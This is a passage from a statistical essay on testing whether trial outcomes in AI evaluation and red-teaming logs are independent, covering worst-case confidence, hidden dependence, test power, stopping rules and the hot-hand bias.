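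The 75% therefore goes to a failure rate of exactly 0.1%, the highest rate that still meets the target. The other 25% goes to a rate barely above 1%, the lowest that breaks the limit. The 5% for clustering goes there too, in its most extreme form, with λ equal to 1. After n clean trials, the confidence that the system meets the limit is G/(G + B), where

G = 0.75 × 0.999^n

B = 0.20 × 0.99^n + 0.05 × 0.99.

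G is the weight of the acceptable system. B is the sum of the weights of two unacceptable systems, one with independent trials and one whose outcomes copy each other. The last term of B doesn't contain n, so no number of clean trials reduces it.

| Clean trials | Independence certain | 5% confidence in clustering | 5% in clustering, and the system may be perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
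| 100 | 88.1% | 84.7% | 85.9% |
| 360 | 98.7% | 90.5% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 84.8% | 93.8% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 43.0% | 93.8% |

With a 5% doubt, confidence rises to about 90.5% after 360 clean trials and then falls. At first, each clean trial counts heavily against an unacceptable system with independent failures and only slightly against the acceptable one. 1,000 clean trials practically rule out the unacceptable system with independent failures. But the acceptable system, which fails once in 1,000 trials on average, would probably have failed by then too, and it would have a clean record after 3,000 trials only 5% of the time. The best explanation of the record is then that all outcomes are copies of each other.

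Salako and Zhao give this a practical meaning. The test inputs may all have been easy, or the procedure that generates them may never produce the inputs that make the software fail. The judge may also be missing failures. In each case, we would expect a long record without failures, however often the system fails in use. An evaluator who sees 3,000 jailbreak attempts fail against a model thought to be jailbroken once in 1,000 attempts might reasonably begin to suspect a problem with the attacks or the grading.

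A doubt about alternation has no visible effect on these figures. Alternation needs failures, and a clean record is evidence against it.

The last column of the table shows what changes if the 75% is confidence in a failure rate of exactly zero. A perfect system never fails, so a clean record never counts against it and confidence no longer falls. It can't reach certainty either, because perfect software and copied outcomes explain a clean record almost equally well. The limit is

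0.75/(0.75 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 93.8%.

Salako and Zhao think a reactor's protection system could be perfect, because it can be simple enough to contain no faults. They don't accept that assumption for self-driving cars, whose software relies on imperfect machine learning, and it would be just as hard to defend for a language model.

A few failures can raise the worst-case confidence. If every outcome copied the one before, no log could contain both passes and failures, so one failure among many passes rules this out. The worst remaining prior has weaker clustering, so a long clean stretch after the failure eventually becomes improbable for an unacceptable system, and confidence can again approach 100%. Every additional failure greatly increases the number of clean trials needed, and consecutive failures increase it further. But if the failures are few and isolated and the assessor was at least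 as confident in clustering as in the target, the worst-case confidence is zero however many clean trials follow.

### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

An evaluator could reasonably object that nobody can act on such results. Hardly anyone believes that a system fails just over 1% of the time and that its outcomes are perfect copies of each other, yet this possibility determines the answer. The effect can be large. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, the software passes 100,000 tests, and the assessor rules out a failure rate of zero and wants 99% confidence. The tests support a failure rate below 0.0047% if the assessor is certain that outcomes are independent, but nothing better than 10% if the assessor has just 0.35% confidence that they cluster.

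Salako and Zhao reply that the worst prior is consistent with everything the assessor has said. Anyone who finds it absurd must know something that rules it out, and should state and justify that knowledge. They also say the method is not always pessimistic, because its answer stays close to the usual calculation when there is little doubt about independence or after few trials, as the first rows of the table show. They advise assessors to check case by case how much the independence assumption matters, and to do so before testing begins, because some combinations of prior beliefs make testing futile.

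The reply is a convincing defence of the method's logic, but the assessor must still find a figure for the doubt about clustering, and the result depends on it. After a few hundred clean trials in the example, the assessor learns almost nothing new about the 5% from further testing, and the data contain no failures from which to estimate it. The calculation is most useful in reverse, to find how small the doubt must be to support a given claim. If the system may be perfect, a final confidence of 95% requires a doubt about clustering of no more than 4%, and 99% requires less than 0.8%.

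Only evidence from outside the campaign can reduce the doubt that far. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same attacks and the same judge on a model known to have the weakness. If that model fails as often as it should, the attacks work and the judge detects their successes, which rules out two of the main reasons for a misleadingly clean record. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them. A control doesn't address conditions that affect only the tested system, such as an overloaded server or an unusual system prompt, so the evaluator still needs campaigns under different conditions.

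## Whether a strongly dependent sequence can pass the tests

A good test of the log can detect some, but not all, dependence strong enough to make an error bar wrong, as three artificial sequences show. A log that repeats every four trials and a sequence built from blocks of three both pass the usual tests, but a suitable test detects the dependence in each. A campaign that keeps one hidden failure rate throughout passes every valid test of its log.

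### A log that repeats every four trials

Suppose an evaluator sends 100 trials to four servers in turn, and the last two servers always fail. The log is then "pass, pass, fail, fail", 25 times over:

0011 0011 0011 … 0011

Anyone who has seen a dozen of these outcomes can predict the rest, but the runs test does not detect this dependence. The log has 50 streaks. If its 50 passes and 50 failures were in random order, the expected number would be 1 + 2 × 50 × 50/100 = 51, with a standard deviation of 5.0, so z is −0.2. The transition table shows no sign of dependence either.

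| | Next trial passes | Next trial fails |
|---|---|---|
| After a pass | 25 | 25 |
| After a failure | 24 | 25 |

The sequence's chi-square statistic is 0.01, below the threshold of 3.84. Both tests use only pairs of adjacent outcomes, and in this sequence one outcome doesn't help predict the next, although the previous two together determine it.

Pairwise betting can't detect the dependence either. The log divides into the pairs 00, 11, 00, 11 and so on, so the two outcomes in a pair never differ and the bettor never places a bet. This doesn't contradict the guarantee that Saha and Ramdas prove, which requires failures to be more likely, or less likely, after a failure than after a pass.

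Tests that look further back detect the dependence. Every outcome is the opposite of the one two places earlier, so the estimated autocorrelation is 0.01 at lag 1 and −0.98 at lag 2. The Ljung–Box statistic is 0.01 with one lag and about 100 with two, above the threshold of 5.99. The parallel games of Ramdas and colleagues also detect it if they include a bettor who looks two outcomes back. That bettor starts with 15 cents and exceeds $20 in fewer than 20 trials.

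The gap test also detects the pattern. The log has 25 gaps of 1, 24 gaps of 3 and no others. Independent trials with a 50% failure rate would give about 24.5 gaps of 1, 12 gaps of 2 and 6 gaps of 3, so the chi-square statistic is 71 on 3 degrees of freedom.

A tester who compares failure counts across batches will miss the pattern unless they also check whether the counts vary too little. Batches of ten alternate between four and six failures, which gives X² = 4 on 9 degrees of freedom, and batches of four all contain exactly two failures, which gives X² = 0. Any 100 consecutive trials contain exactly 50 failures, so the usual margin of error of 10 percentage points is too wide, and an evaluator who overlooked the pattern would be too cautious about the overall failure rate.

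### Blocks of three

Checking every distance still does not detect all dependence. For example, a sequence can consist of blocks of three trials, where new fair coin tosses decide the first two outcomes in each block and the third trial fails exactly when those two differ. Writing 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the only possible blocks are 000, 011, 101 and 110, each with probability 1/4.

Every pair of trials in this sequence is independent:

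- The first two trials of a block are separate coin tosses.
- If the first trial passes, the third fails when the second does, which has probability 1/2. If the first trial fails, the third fails when the second passes, which also has probability 1/2. The first outcome therefore doesn't change the probability of the third, and by symmetry neither does the second.
- Trials in different blocks depend on different tosses.

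All autocorrelations are therefore zero, although the first two outcomes of each block completely determine the third.

The runs test, the transition table and the Ljung–Box test all examine results in pairs, so in a long log of this kind each rejects independence about 5% of the time, as it would for independent trials. Ryabko (2017), in *Independence clustering (without a matrix)*, faces the same problem when sorting variables into groups that are independent of each other, and concludes that comparing the variables in pairs is "of no use".

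A test on triples does detect the dependence. A tester who knows where the blocks begin can count the failures in each, and the count is always 0 or 2. Independent trials with a failure rate near 50% would give an odd count about half the time, so the probability of ten even counts in a row would be about one in 1,000.

A tester who doesn't know about the blocks needs more data. Averaged over all positions in a block, a trial fails 67% of the time after two different outcomes and 33% of the time after two equal ones. A bettor who uses the previous two outcomes can exploit this pattern, but would typically need more than 200 trials to reach $20. The gap test can also detect the pattern, because a gap of 2 involves three trials. About 33% of the gaps are 2 and 4% are 3, whereas independent trials would give 25% and 12.5%.

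The construction extends to blocks of any length. In a block of k + 1 trials, fair coin tosses decide the first k outcomes, and the last is set so that the number of failures in the block is even. Any k outcomes of the block are then independent, so a test that uses no more than k trials at a time misses the dependence. The tester can examine more trials at a time, but each added trial doubles the number of possible patterns, from 8 for three trials to 1,024 for ten, and the tester needs enough data to estimate how often each pattern occurs.

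This hidden dependence doesn't affect the error bar, though, because the variance of the failure rate has terms only for single trials and pairs. If all pairs are independent, the design effect is exactly 1, and a tester who wants only the standard error can ignore dependence among triples.

Assuming independence does give wrong results for several trials taken together, and the formulas for pass^3 and pass@3 would both underestimate the true rates. All three trials of a block pass 25% of the time, compared with 12.5% under independence, and at least one always passes, compared with 87.5% of the time under independence. However, it is hard to think of a server fault that would produce this pattern.

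### A campaign with one hidden rate

Dependence can widen the error bar only if some pairs of results are correlated. But the correlations a tester estimates from one log can differ from the true ones.

In the two-rate campaign described earlier, the servers are equally likely to be quiet (10% failures) or overloaded (50%) for the whole campaign, and any two outcomes have a correlation of 0.19. Yet the estimated autocorrelations will be close to zero, because the tester measures each outcome against the log's own failure rate. On quiet servers, the outcomes vary randomly around 10%. The correlation comes from the difference between that 10% and the 30% average over all campaigns, and a log from quiet servers contains no information about that average.

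No cleverer statistic can help. Take any test whose size is at most 5% for every possible failure rate. If the servers are quiet, the trials are i.i.d. with a failure rate of 10%, so the test rejects with a probability of at most 5%. The same holds for overloaded servers and a rate of 50%. Therefore

P(reject) = ½ × P(reject at 10%) + ½ × P(reject at 50%) ≤ 5%.

The argument holds for any statistic, any number of trials and any two rates, including 0% and 100%, where every outcome copies the first. In the earlier example, where one coin toss was copied into every entry of a record, six equal entries were enough to reject independence only because the tester knew the coin was fair. Without that knowledge, even 6,000 equal outcomes are compatible with independent trials that always fail or always pass.

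De Finetti's theorem extends the argument to every exchangeable sequence that could continue without end. In symbols, there is a probability distribution μ over failure rates p (the bag of coins) such that, for every n, a particular log of n trials with s failures has probability

P(log) = ∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ μ(dp).

A test that rejects with probability at most 5% at every p also rejects with probability at most 5% when p is drawn from μ. Conversely, a test that is valid for exchangeable sequences is valid for i.i.d. ones, because every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable.

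*Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (Vovk, 2025) concludes that the two assumptions have exactly the same critical regions, which are the sets of outcomes on which a test may reject. Ramdas and colleagues call it "futile" to test one against the other.

They also warn against confusing a failure rate that persists across trials with one that is redrawn before each trial. Suppose one coin lands heads 30% of the time and another 70%. Someone who picks a coin at random and keeps tossing it ends up with 30% or 70% heads. Someone who picks again before every toss ends up with half heads, and those tosses are i.i.d. In the two-rate campaign, the trials are dependent because the load on the servers persists from one trial to the next. If the load were redrawn at random before every trial, the trials would be i.i.d. with a failure rate of 30%.

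### Repeating the campaign

Several campaigns make the dependence visible. Two campaigns meet different server conditions half the time, and in 200 trials each they then have about 20 and 100 failures. The pooled failure rate is 30%, so the dispersion statistic is

X² = (40² + 40²)/42 = 76

on one degree of freedom, where the threshold is 3.84. Short campaigns are enough. With 20 trials each, 2 and 10 failures give X² = 7.6 and p = 0.006.

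The number of campaigns matters more than their length, because the test can't detect the dependence if every campaign runs under the same condition. This happens half the time with two campaigns but only once in 32 times with six. Six campaigns of 20 trials will therefore usually reveal a dependence that 100,000 trials in a single campaign can't. De Finetti's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the combined log is no longer exchangeable when trials from the same campaign resemble each other more than trials from different campaigns do.

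Repeating a campaign helps only if the hidden condition shared by its results can vary between repetitions. If that condition is a random seed or a faulty judge that every campaign reuses, repeating the campaign is no better than extending it.

One could also argue that the two-rate campaign contains no dependence. Given the state of the servers, the trials are i.i.d., and the usual error bar is correct for the failure rate in that state. A test that fails to reject independence has therefore not missed any pattern in the log.

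The error bar should not include variation between afternoons when the question is about the campaign itself. For example, an evaluator may want to know whether 20 failures in 200 trials could have been bad luck under the conditions of that afternoon, or may alternate trials of an old and a new version of an agent in one session to see which does better under the same load.

The objection fails when the conclusion has to hold outside the session, as it does when deciding whether to release a model or comparing a score with one from another day. Suppose someone tests the same agent on a quiet day and on an overloaded one, and gets about 10% plus or minus 4 points and 50% plus or minus 7. A reader who took both margins at face value would be sure that the results came from two different agents.

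### What a shuffled record can still reveal

De Finetti's theorem applies to exchangeable sequences that could be extended forever, so it may not hold for a fixed number of trials. Suppose exactly one of two trials fails, and each is equally likely to fail. The sequence is exchangeable, but its outcomes have a correlation of −1. Drawing a coin from a bag and tossing it twice can't produce this correlation, because the covariance between the tosses equals the variance of the hidden rate, which is never negative.

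A benchmark can have the same property. Suppose a model answers each of 100 prompts the same way every time and fails on 20 of them. If an evaluator uses each prompt once, in random order, the log is exchangeable and always contains exactly 20 failures.

According to *Non-algorithmic theory of randomness* (Vovk, 2019), a finite sequence of passes and failures is i.i.d. if and only if it is exchangeable and its number of failures follows a binomial distribution. A perfect shuffle makes the sequence exchangeable, so only the number of failures can then provide evidence against independence. A single count is weak evidence. For example, independent trials with a failure rate of 20% produce exactly 20 failures in 100 trials about 10% of the time.

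*Testing Independence of Exchangeable Random Variables* (Hutter, 2022) examines how much a count can reveal. Exactly 500 ones in a shuffled record of 1,000 outcomes is evidence that somebody arranged the record only if the tester had singled out 500 beforehand. A reader might suspect this anyway, because a fair coin gives exactly 500 heads only 2.5% of the time. The same condition applies to a count of 314,159 in a million trials, which has a probability of at most 0.086% for any coin and matches the first six digits of π. Few testers would have singled out either number beforehand.

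The possible gain is small even then. According to *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025), the difference between the evidence against i.i.d. trials and the evidence against exchangeable ones can reach but not exceed ½ log₂ N for N outcomes. In a betting test, the count can therefore multiply the bettor's wealth by at most √N, up to a constant factor. For 1,000 trials, √N is roughly 30.

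An evaluator who keeps the full text of every answer can detect more than one who records only passes and failures, because the answers can be checked for duplicates. Hutter was thinking of copied images and texts in machine-learning data, but the same reasoning applies here. If the answers are independent and some appear twice, others should appear three or four times. A log in which every answer appears exactly twice is therefore suspicious, whatever order the answers are in. A cache that returned each stored answer once more would produce such a log.

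Hutter turns this into a test by bounding the number of exact pairs. Suppose a particular answer appears λ times on average in n trials. The probability that it appears exactly twice is about λ²e^(−λ)/2. Dividing this by λ, the average number of places the answer takes up in the log, gives λe^(−λ)/2 expected exact pairs per place. The maximum, at λ = 1, is 1/(2e), or 0.184. So 100 independent answers should contain no more than about 18 exact pairs on average, however the model distributes its answers. The cache would produce 50, and the probability of getting that many from independent answers is below one in a billion.

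Hutter's other tests check for further irregularities in how many items appear once, twice and so on. In one simulated setting, the two best tests rejected independence in at least 99.6% of the data sets in which every item had a duplicate. None of the tests detected near-copies, such as answers that differ by one word.

If all the items differ, no test of this kind can reject independence, however strongly the items are correlated. The tests use no knowledge of what the items are. Two identical 1,000-word answers among 98 different ones would alarm a human reader, but Hutter's tests treat them like two equal numbers. Hutter therefore describes the tests as universally valid "but also very weak".

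### What the general theorems guarantee

The repeating log and the blocks of three each failed a suitable test. Mathematicians have proved that a single procedure can eventually detect the dependence in every such sequence if the process is *stationary* and *ergodic*. Stationary means that its probabilities stay the same if the log starts later. Ergodic means that any event that doesn't depend on where the log starts has a probability of either 0 or 1. One endless log is then enough to determine every long-run frequency of the process.

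Both sequences meet these conditions if the log starts at a random point in the cycle or block. The two-rate campaign is stationary but not ergodic, because its long-run failure rate is 10% with probability one half, and whether it is 10% doesn't depend on where the log starts.

*Testing stationary processes for independence* (Morvai and Weiss, 2011) gives a test that distinguishes i.i.d. processes from all other stationary ergodic ones, for graded scores as well as passes and failures. The test is *strongly consistent*, which means that it gives a new verdict as the data grow and, with probability one, is wrong only a finite number of times.

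*Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process* (Khaleghi and Lugosi, 2021) reaches the same result by estimating how strongly the past and the future of the sequence depend on each other. The mixing coefficient α(m) is the largest possible difference between P(A and B) and P(A) × P(B), where A is an event in the past and B is an event at least m places later. The sum of these coefficients over all m is zero if and only if the trials are i.i.d. The test estimates this sum from increasingly long patterns and reports independence if the estimate is below a threshold that shrinks towards zero.

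To choose a wide enough window, a tester might also want to know how far back the dependence reaches. *On classifying processes* (Morvai and Weiss, 2007) reports David Bailey's 1976 finding that a procedure can learn whether a process is independent. Bailey also indicated how to extend this to Markov chains of a given order, in which the next outcome depends only on a fixed number of earlier ones. But he found that no procedure can learn whether a process is a mixing Markov chain (one that gradually forgets its past) if the order may be any finite number. So a tester can eventually detect dependence from the data, but can't always learn whether it is limited to a finite number of past outcomes.

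Testing whether two logs are independent of each other is harder than testing for independence within one log. An evaluator might want to know, for example, whether two agents on separate machines, each producing its own series of results, are influencing each other. Ryabko's monograph *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* (2019) shows that for stationary ergodic processes, no test can both keep its false alarm rate below a fixed level and eventually detect every dependence. Such a test is possible if both processes are Markov chains or hidden Markov processes of a given order.

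Yao (2026), in *Independence Is Not Always Consistently Testable*, proves a stronger result that doesn't require a fixed limit on false alarms. If a test's power approaches 100% for every dependent pair of processes, then for some independent pair its false alarm rate keeps returning to about 50% or more, however much data the tester collects.

Two pairs of machines illustrate the idea behind the proof. In the first pair, both machines alternate strictly between pass and fail, and a shared clock keeps them in step. In the second pair, the machines are independent. Each also alternates, except that it repeats an outcome once in a very long cycle, and the two cycles have different lengths. Over a stretch much shorter than the cycles, the independent machines usually alternate without a break, and about half the time they happen to be in step, just like the first pair. The tester can't tell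 that this agreement is a coincidence without waiting for the machines to fall out of step. Yao combines infinitely many such pairs with ever longer cycles, chosen to defeat the given test, so that no waiting time is long enough.

A test of a single log avoids this difficulty because independent trials have no slowly changing patterns. Their frequencies converge at a known rate, so the tester knows how much deviation to allow at each stage.

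### What "consistent" leaves unsaid

Strong consistency doesn't guarantee a correct verdict after 200 trials. The last mistake comes at a time that depends on the process and on chance, and the tester never learns that this time has passed. Strong consistency also doesn't limit the false alarm rate at any particular number of trials.

The sample sizes in the proofs give no practical guidance. For a coefficient closely related to α, Khaleghi and Lugosi's formula requires more than 2¹³⁴ (about 10⁴⁰) trials just to examine patterns of three pass/fail outcomes. The bound is deliberately crude, and a test on triples needs far fewer trials to detect the blocks of three.

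No single number of trials is enough to detect dependence in every sequence that has it, and better proofs could not change this. If the blocks described above have 201 trials instead of three, 200 consecutive trials never include a whole block. Their results then have the same distribution as 200 tosses of a fair coin, so a test with a size of 5% rejects independence at most 5% of the time.

Without stationarity, even an infinitely long log may not be enough to show that a sequence is not i.i.d. Ramdas and colleagues give the example of a sequence whose first trial has one failure rate and whose later trials all share another. An agent that is slower on its first trial because nothing is cached yet might produce such a sequence. Only the first outcome carries any evidence of the difference, so more trials cannot help.

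A test can also miss the dependence that matters most for the error bar when the process satisfies the conditions of the theorem. Suppose the servers in the two-rate campaign have a one in 10,000 chance of switching between quiet and overloaded after each trial. The process is now ergodic, and a consistent test will eventually detect the dependence. But the servers switch during only 2% of campaigns of 200 trials. In the other 98%, the log looks just like one from a campaign that never switches. A test with a size of 5% therefore rejects independence in at most 7% of all campaigns, even though the design effect is still about 38.

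## How many trials a test needs, and when it raises a false alarm

Even the right test for the kind of dependence in a log can miss it if the log is too short. A test can also reject independence when no trial affected any other. Both errors happen easily at the sample sizes evaluators use, from a few trials per task to a few hundred in total.

### Trials needed to detect a correlation

If n trials are independent, the estimated correlation between neighbouring outcomes varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. A two-sided test with a size of 5% rejects independence when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. If the true correlation is r, the estimates vary around r instead, with nearly the same standard deviation. For 80% of them to exceed the threshold, r must lie 0.84 standard deviations above it. This gives

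r = (1.96 + 0.84)/√n, or n = (2.8/r)².

| Correlation between neighbours | Trials for 80% power | Power with 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 196 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 784 | 17% |
| 0.05 | 3,136 | 8% |

Halving the correlation quadruples the number of trials needed to detect it. A tester who looks only for clustering, and not for alternation, can replace 1.96 with 1.64 and needs about a fifth fewer trials. Ritzwoller and Romano derive this one-sided version for a failure rate of 50%, and its predictions closely matched their simulations of 100 trials.

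A different test would not help much, because the amount of information in the log limits what any test can detect. In Klotz's model, no unbiased test has more power than the runs test. According to Ishibashi and Hino, David found the runs test "reasonably powerful" against Markov dependence in 1947.

The formula underestimates the number of trials needed if only some tasks produce dependent trials. When half of them do, the tester needs four times as many trials in total. The formula also gives too low a number if the failure probability shifts only after several identical outcomes in a row. Compared with a shift of the same size that begins after one outcome, a shift that begins after three requires four times as many trials with the best of Ritzwoller and Romano's comparisons, and sixteen times as many if the tester looks only at the single preceding outcome.

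Ritzwoller and Romano apply these results to the basketball experiments on the "hot hand". If half of all players shot 3.8 percentage points better after three hits in a row and 3.8 points worse after three misses, a test would need about 17,000 shots for 80% power by their formula. They consider an effect of that size generous, since 3.8 points is half the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of professional players' shooting percentages. The 1985 experiment had about 2,500 shots, which gives a power of about 24%, and the largest of the four experiments they examined had 8,400. The 1985 experiment found no hot hand, but with so little power, that was weak evidence that none existed.

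### The harm from dependence that a test misses

Low power matters less if the missed dependence hardly changes the error bar. For a first-order Markov chain, the variance formula that Muia and Longla derive is equivalent to a design effect of

(1 + r)/(1 − r)

in long campaigns. A correlation of 0.1 multiplies the variance by 1.22, so the correct standard error is 11% larger than the i.i.d. figure. A nominal 95% interval still contains the true failure rate about 92% of the time. An evaluator with 100 trials will probably miss this dependence, but will lose little by it.

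In longer campaigns, the first-order dependence that a test misses also tends to distort the error bar less. With 100 trials, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.28, which would make the correct standard error a third larger than the usual one. With 1,000 trials, it has the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.09, which would make the correct standard error only 9% larger. A test will usually find any first-order dependence strong enough to distort the error bar seriously.

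By contrast, if a common cause gives every pair of outcomes in a campaign of 200 trials a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the observed pass rate is eleven times the i.i.d. figure, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true average rate only about 45% of the time. With 1,000 trials, the variance is 51 times the i.i.d. figure. As explained earlier, no test of the log can detect this dependence.

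Dependence that changes slowly lies between these cases. Suppose a server alternates between two hidden states with failure rates of 20% and 40%, and has a 2% chance of switching after each trial. The correlation between neighbouring trials is only 0.046, so a test of that correlation needs about 3,750 trials for 80% power. In a first-order chain, the same correlation would raise the variance of the measured failure rate by 10% compared with independent trials. Here the variance more than triples, because the correlation fades slowly as trials get further apart.

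Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy*, explain that a single hit in basketball is only a weak signal that a player has entered a better state, so tests based on streak counts or on the correlation between neighbouring results have little power to detect hidden states. A test that pools more outcomes has more power. For example, comparing failure counts in batches of 25 would detect the two-state server about 80% of the time with roughly 1,000 trials.

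### Rare failures

The rule n = (2.8/r)² also assumes that the log contains many failures. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time, and a failure has a 20% chance of being followed by another. Neighbouring outcomes then have a correlation of (0.20 − 0.01)/0.99 = 0.19. If the failure rate were 50%, a test on 300 trials would detect this correlation about 91% of the time.

With a failure rate of 1%, 300 trials contain three failures on average. These come in about 2.4 bursts, because 80% of failures are the last of their burst. 20% of bursts contain more than one failure, so 300 trials contain an average of 2.4 × 0.20 = 0.48 such bursts. The chance that they contain none is about e^(−0.48), or 62%.

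In those 62% of campaigns, no two failures are adjacent, so a test for clustering between neighbouring trials has nothing to detect. In the rest, one adjacent pair may not be enough to reject independence. If a log of 300 trials has four failures, 4.0% of its shuffles contain an adjacent pair, so one pair is enough. If it has five failures, 6.5% of shuffles do, and rejection requires a second pair. Overall, a shuffling test that counts adjacent failures rejects independence in about 31% of these campaigns.

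About 9% of the campaigns contain no failures. Every shuffle of such a log is identical, so no test of the outcomes can reject independence. If a system never failed, its evaluator has to rely on the worst-case calculations described earlier or on evidence from outside the log.

Failures can cluster without being adjacent. Suppose the only failures in 300 trials occur at trials 120, 123 and 128. The log has seven streaks, the most that three failures can produce, so the runs test detects no clustering. But only about 0.2% of shuffles place all three within nine consecutive trials. A test based on the distance between failures would reject independence, provided the tester had chosen that statistic beforehand.

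Banks face the same difficulty, since their risk models should be violated on only 1% or 5% of days. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* reports simulations of 572 days for the version of Christoffersen's test that checks the violation rate and independence together. With a correlation of 0.20, the power was 83.9% when violations occurred on 5% of days and 42.6% when they occurred on 1%. If 0.20 is the correlation between consecutive days, the rule for neighbouring outcomes would have predicted a power above 99%. Power depends heavily on the number of violations, and 572 days contain about 29 at the 5% rate and about six at the 1% rate.

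Other studies of banks' tests agree. Małecka (2021) notes that Christoffersen's test became the industry standard, but cites four studies from 1999 to 2017 that found its power unsatisfactory. One of them, *Backtesting Value‐at‐Risk*, found that tests based on the number of days between violations had considerably more power in realistic situations. In another simulation study, of markets where turbulence persists, Małecka also found these tests superior to the Markov test. A likely reason is that violations in a turbulent month are often several days apart. An evaluator with few failures should therefore examine the gaps between failures as well as adjacent pairs of results.

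### Trials grouped by task

The order of trials in a benchmark's log can make independent trials look strongly dependent. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks ten times each, and the log groups the trials by task. The agent fails 10% of the time on five tasks and 90% of the time on the other five, and all trials are independent given the task.

Suppose a log contains 100 trials of ten tasks, grouped by task, and each task has a pass rate of either 0.1 or 0.9. Two neighbouring trials of the same task differ with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the 90 such pairs produce about 16 changes of outcome. If the tasks are in random order, the nine boundaries between them add about five more, which gives about 22 streaks. An i.i.d. sequence with 50 passes and 50 failures would have 51 streaks on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The runs test therefore gives z = −5.8 and rejects independence,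 although the only cause is that some tasks are harder than others.

Widening the error bar after the test rejects independence could be a mistake. The i.i.d. formula gives a standard error of 5 percentage points, but the correct figure is 3 points for a claim about these ten tasks and about 13 points for a claim about new tasks of the same kind. The evaluator can't determine from the rejection which of these claims is at issue.

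The remedy is to shuffle outcomes only within each task, as in Ritzwoller and Romano's joint test. This reduces the test's power, because tasks whose trials all pass or all fail contribute nothing. If 100 tasks have five trials each and 80 of the tasks have uniform results, as was typical in the programming benchmark that Zhou and colleagues repeated, only 80 pairs of neighbouring trials remain. For comparison, a single log of 80 trials would detect a correlation of 0.1 only about 15% of the time.

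Evaluators who haven't started yet can also run all the trials in random order. Neighbouring trials then usually belong to different tasks, and the tester can shuffle the whole log. This works well for detecting a disturbance that affects everything for an hour, such as an overloaded server, but poorly for detecting a cache that repeats earlier answers to the same task, since those trials are now far apart.

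### A failure rate that drifts

A failure rate can change during a campaign even if no outcome influences another. In Erdem's study, one model's SQL injections succeeded in 84% of the first 50 trials and 54% of the last 50. A shift of this size alone produces a correlation of about 0.1 between neighbouring outcomes when the tester measures them against the overall average, because neighbours usually come from the same half.

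If the pass rate drifts slowly during a run, rejecting the i.i.d. model is correct because the trials aren't identically distributed. The rejection becomes a false alarm if the tester concludes that one failure makes the next more likely. To distinguish drift from this kind of dependence, the tester can shuffle outcomes only within short blocks, such as 20 trials, in which the rate has little time to change. If neighbouring outcomes are still more alike in the original order than in the shuffles, slow drift alone doesn't explain the similarity.

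A test that compares neighbouring results is also an inefficient way to find drift. It would detect a shift as large as Erdem's in fewer than 20% of campaigns of 100 trials, whereas comparing the two halves directly gave p = 0.002. An evaluator who finds such a shift should report the periods separately.

### Stopping at the first success

Red-teamers often repeat an attack until it works. A successful attack counts as a failure, so every completed series is passes followed by one failure. If the k trials in a series were shuffled, the failure would be equally likely to be in any position, but the stopping rule always puts it last.

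If a series of attacks stops at the first success, the model's only failure is always the last of the k trials. A test for whether failures come late then gives a p-value of 1/k, which is 0.05 or lower for any series of at least 20 trials. If the attacks are independent and work 5% of the time, 0.95¹⁹ or 38% of series last that long, so the test raises a false alarm in 38% of series instead of 5%. The runs test is less sensitive to the position of the failure, but it also raises too many false alarms. A failure at either end gives two streaks instead of three, which happens in 2/k of the shuffles, so the test rejects independence in series of 40 trials or more, which make up 14% of all series.

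To avoid this, the tester can join all the series for one attack in chronological order. Stopping after a success and starting again doesn't change the probability of the next outcome, so independent trials with a constant success rate still form an i.i.d. sequence when joined. The tester should leave the last trial in place while shuffling the rest, because the red-teamer decided to end there. The betting tests described earlier need no such adjustment, since they allow any stopping rule. With either kind of test, different attacks should stay separate because they may have different success rates.

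### The share of failures that follow a failure

The bias that Miller and Sanjurjo discovered affects any finite sequence of independent trials when we measure what share of the trials right after a failure also fail. The eight possible results of three fair coin tosses show why.

| Tosses | Heads among tosses that follow a head | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| HHT | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| HTH | 0 of 1 | 0 |
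| HTT | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| THH | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| THT | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| TTH, TTT | none | undefined |

The eight sequences are equally probable, and the six defined shares average 2.5/6 = 5/12, which is below 1/2. Pooling the tosses gives the expected 1/2, since four of the eight tosses that follow a head are heads. The average of the shares is too low because it gives HHH, where both tosses that follow a head are heads, the same weight as HTT, where the only such toss is a tail.

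For longer sequences, suppose n trials contain f failures. If one of the failures is set aside, the other n − 1 trials contain f − 1 failures, and Miller and Sanjurjo prove that the expected share of failures after a failure is (f − 1)/(n − 1). After a pass, the other n − 1 trials still contain all f failures, so the expected share is f/(n − 1). The difference is

−1/(n − 1),

whatever the failure rate.

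This difference is only one percentage point with 100 trials, but 25 points with five trials per task. An evaluator who averaged it over hundreds of tasks could confidently conclude that a failure makes the next one less likely, even though the trials were independent. The bias also grows with the length of the preceding streak. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is 35%.

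The correction changed the result of the 1985 basketball experiment. On average, players' shooting percentage had been 3 points higher after three hits than after three misses, which seemed too small to matter. Correcting for the bias raised the difference to 13 points (p < 0.01), and Miller and Sanjurjo concluded that the hot hand was real. Ritzwoller and Romano are more cautious. Four of their eight joint tests of all the players rejected independence, but only one still did after they removed a single exceptionally streaky player.

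A shuffling test needs no correction for this bias. To estimate the difference as well, the tester can subtract the average difference across the shuffles, which makes the estimate exactly unbiased if the trials are independent. Miller and Sanjurjo's simulations show that the bias is typically larger if the trials are streaky, so the corrected estimate will then usually still be too low. As a remedy, they also mention running trials until a fixed number have followed a failure. Pooling the counts from many sequences removes most of the bias too, but it creates the false clustering described above when tasks differ in difficulty.

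### Large-sample formulas on short logs

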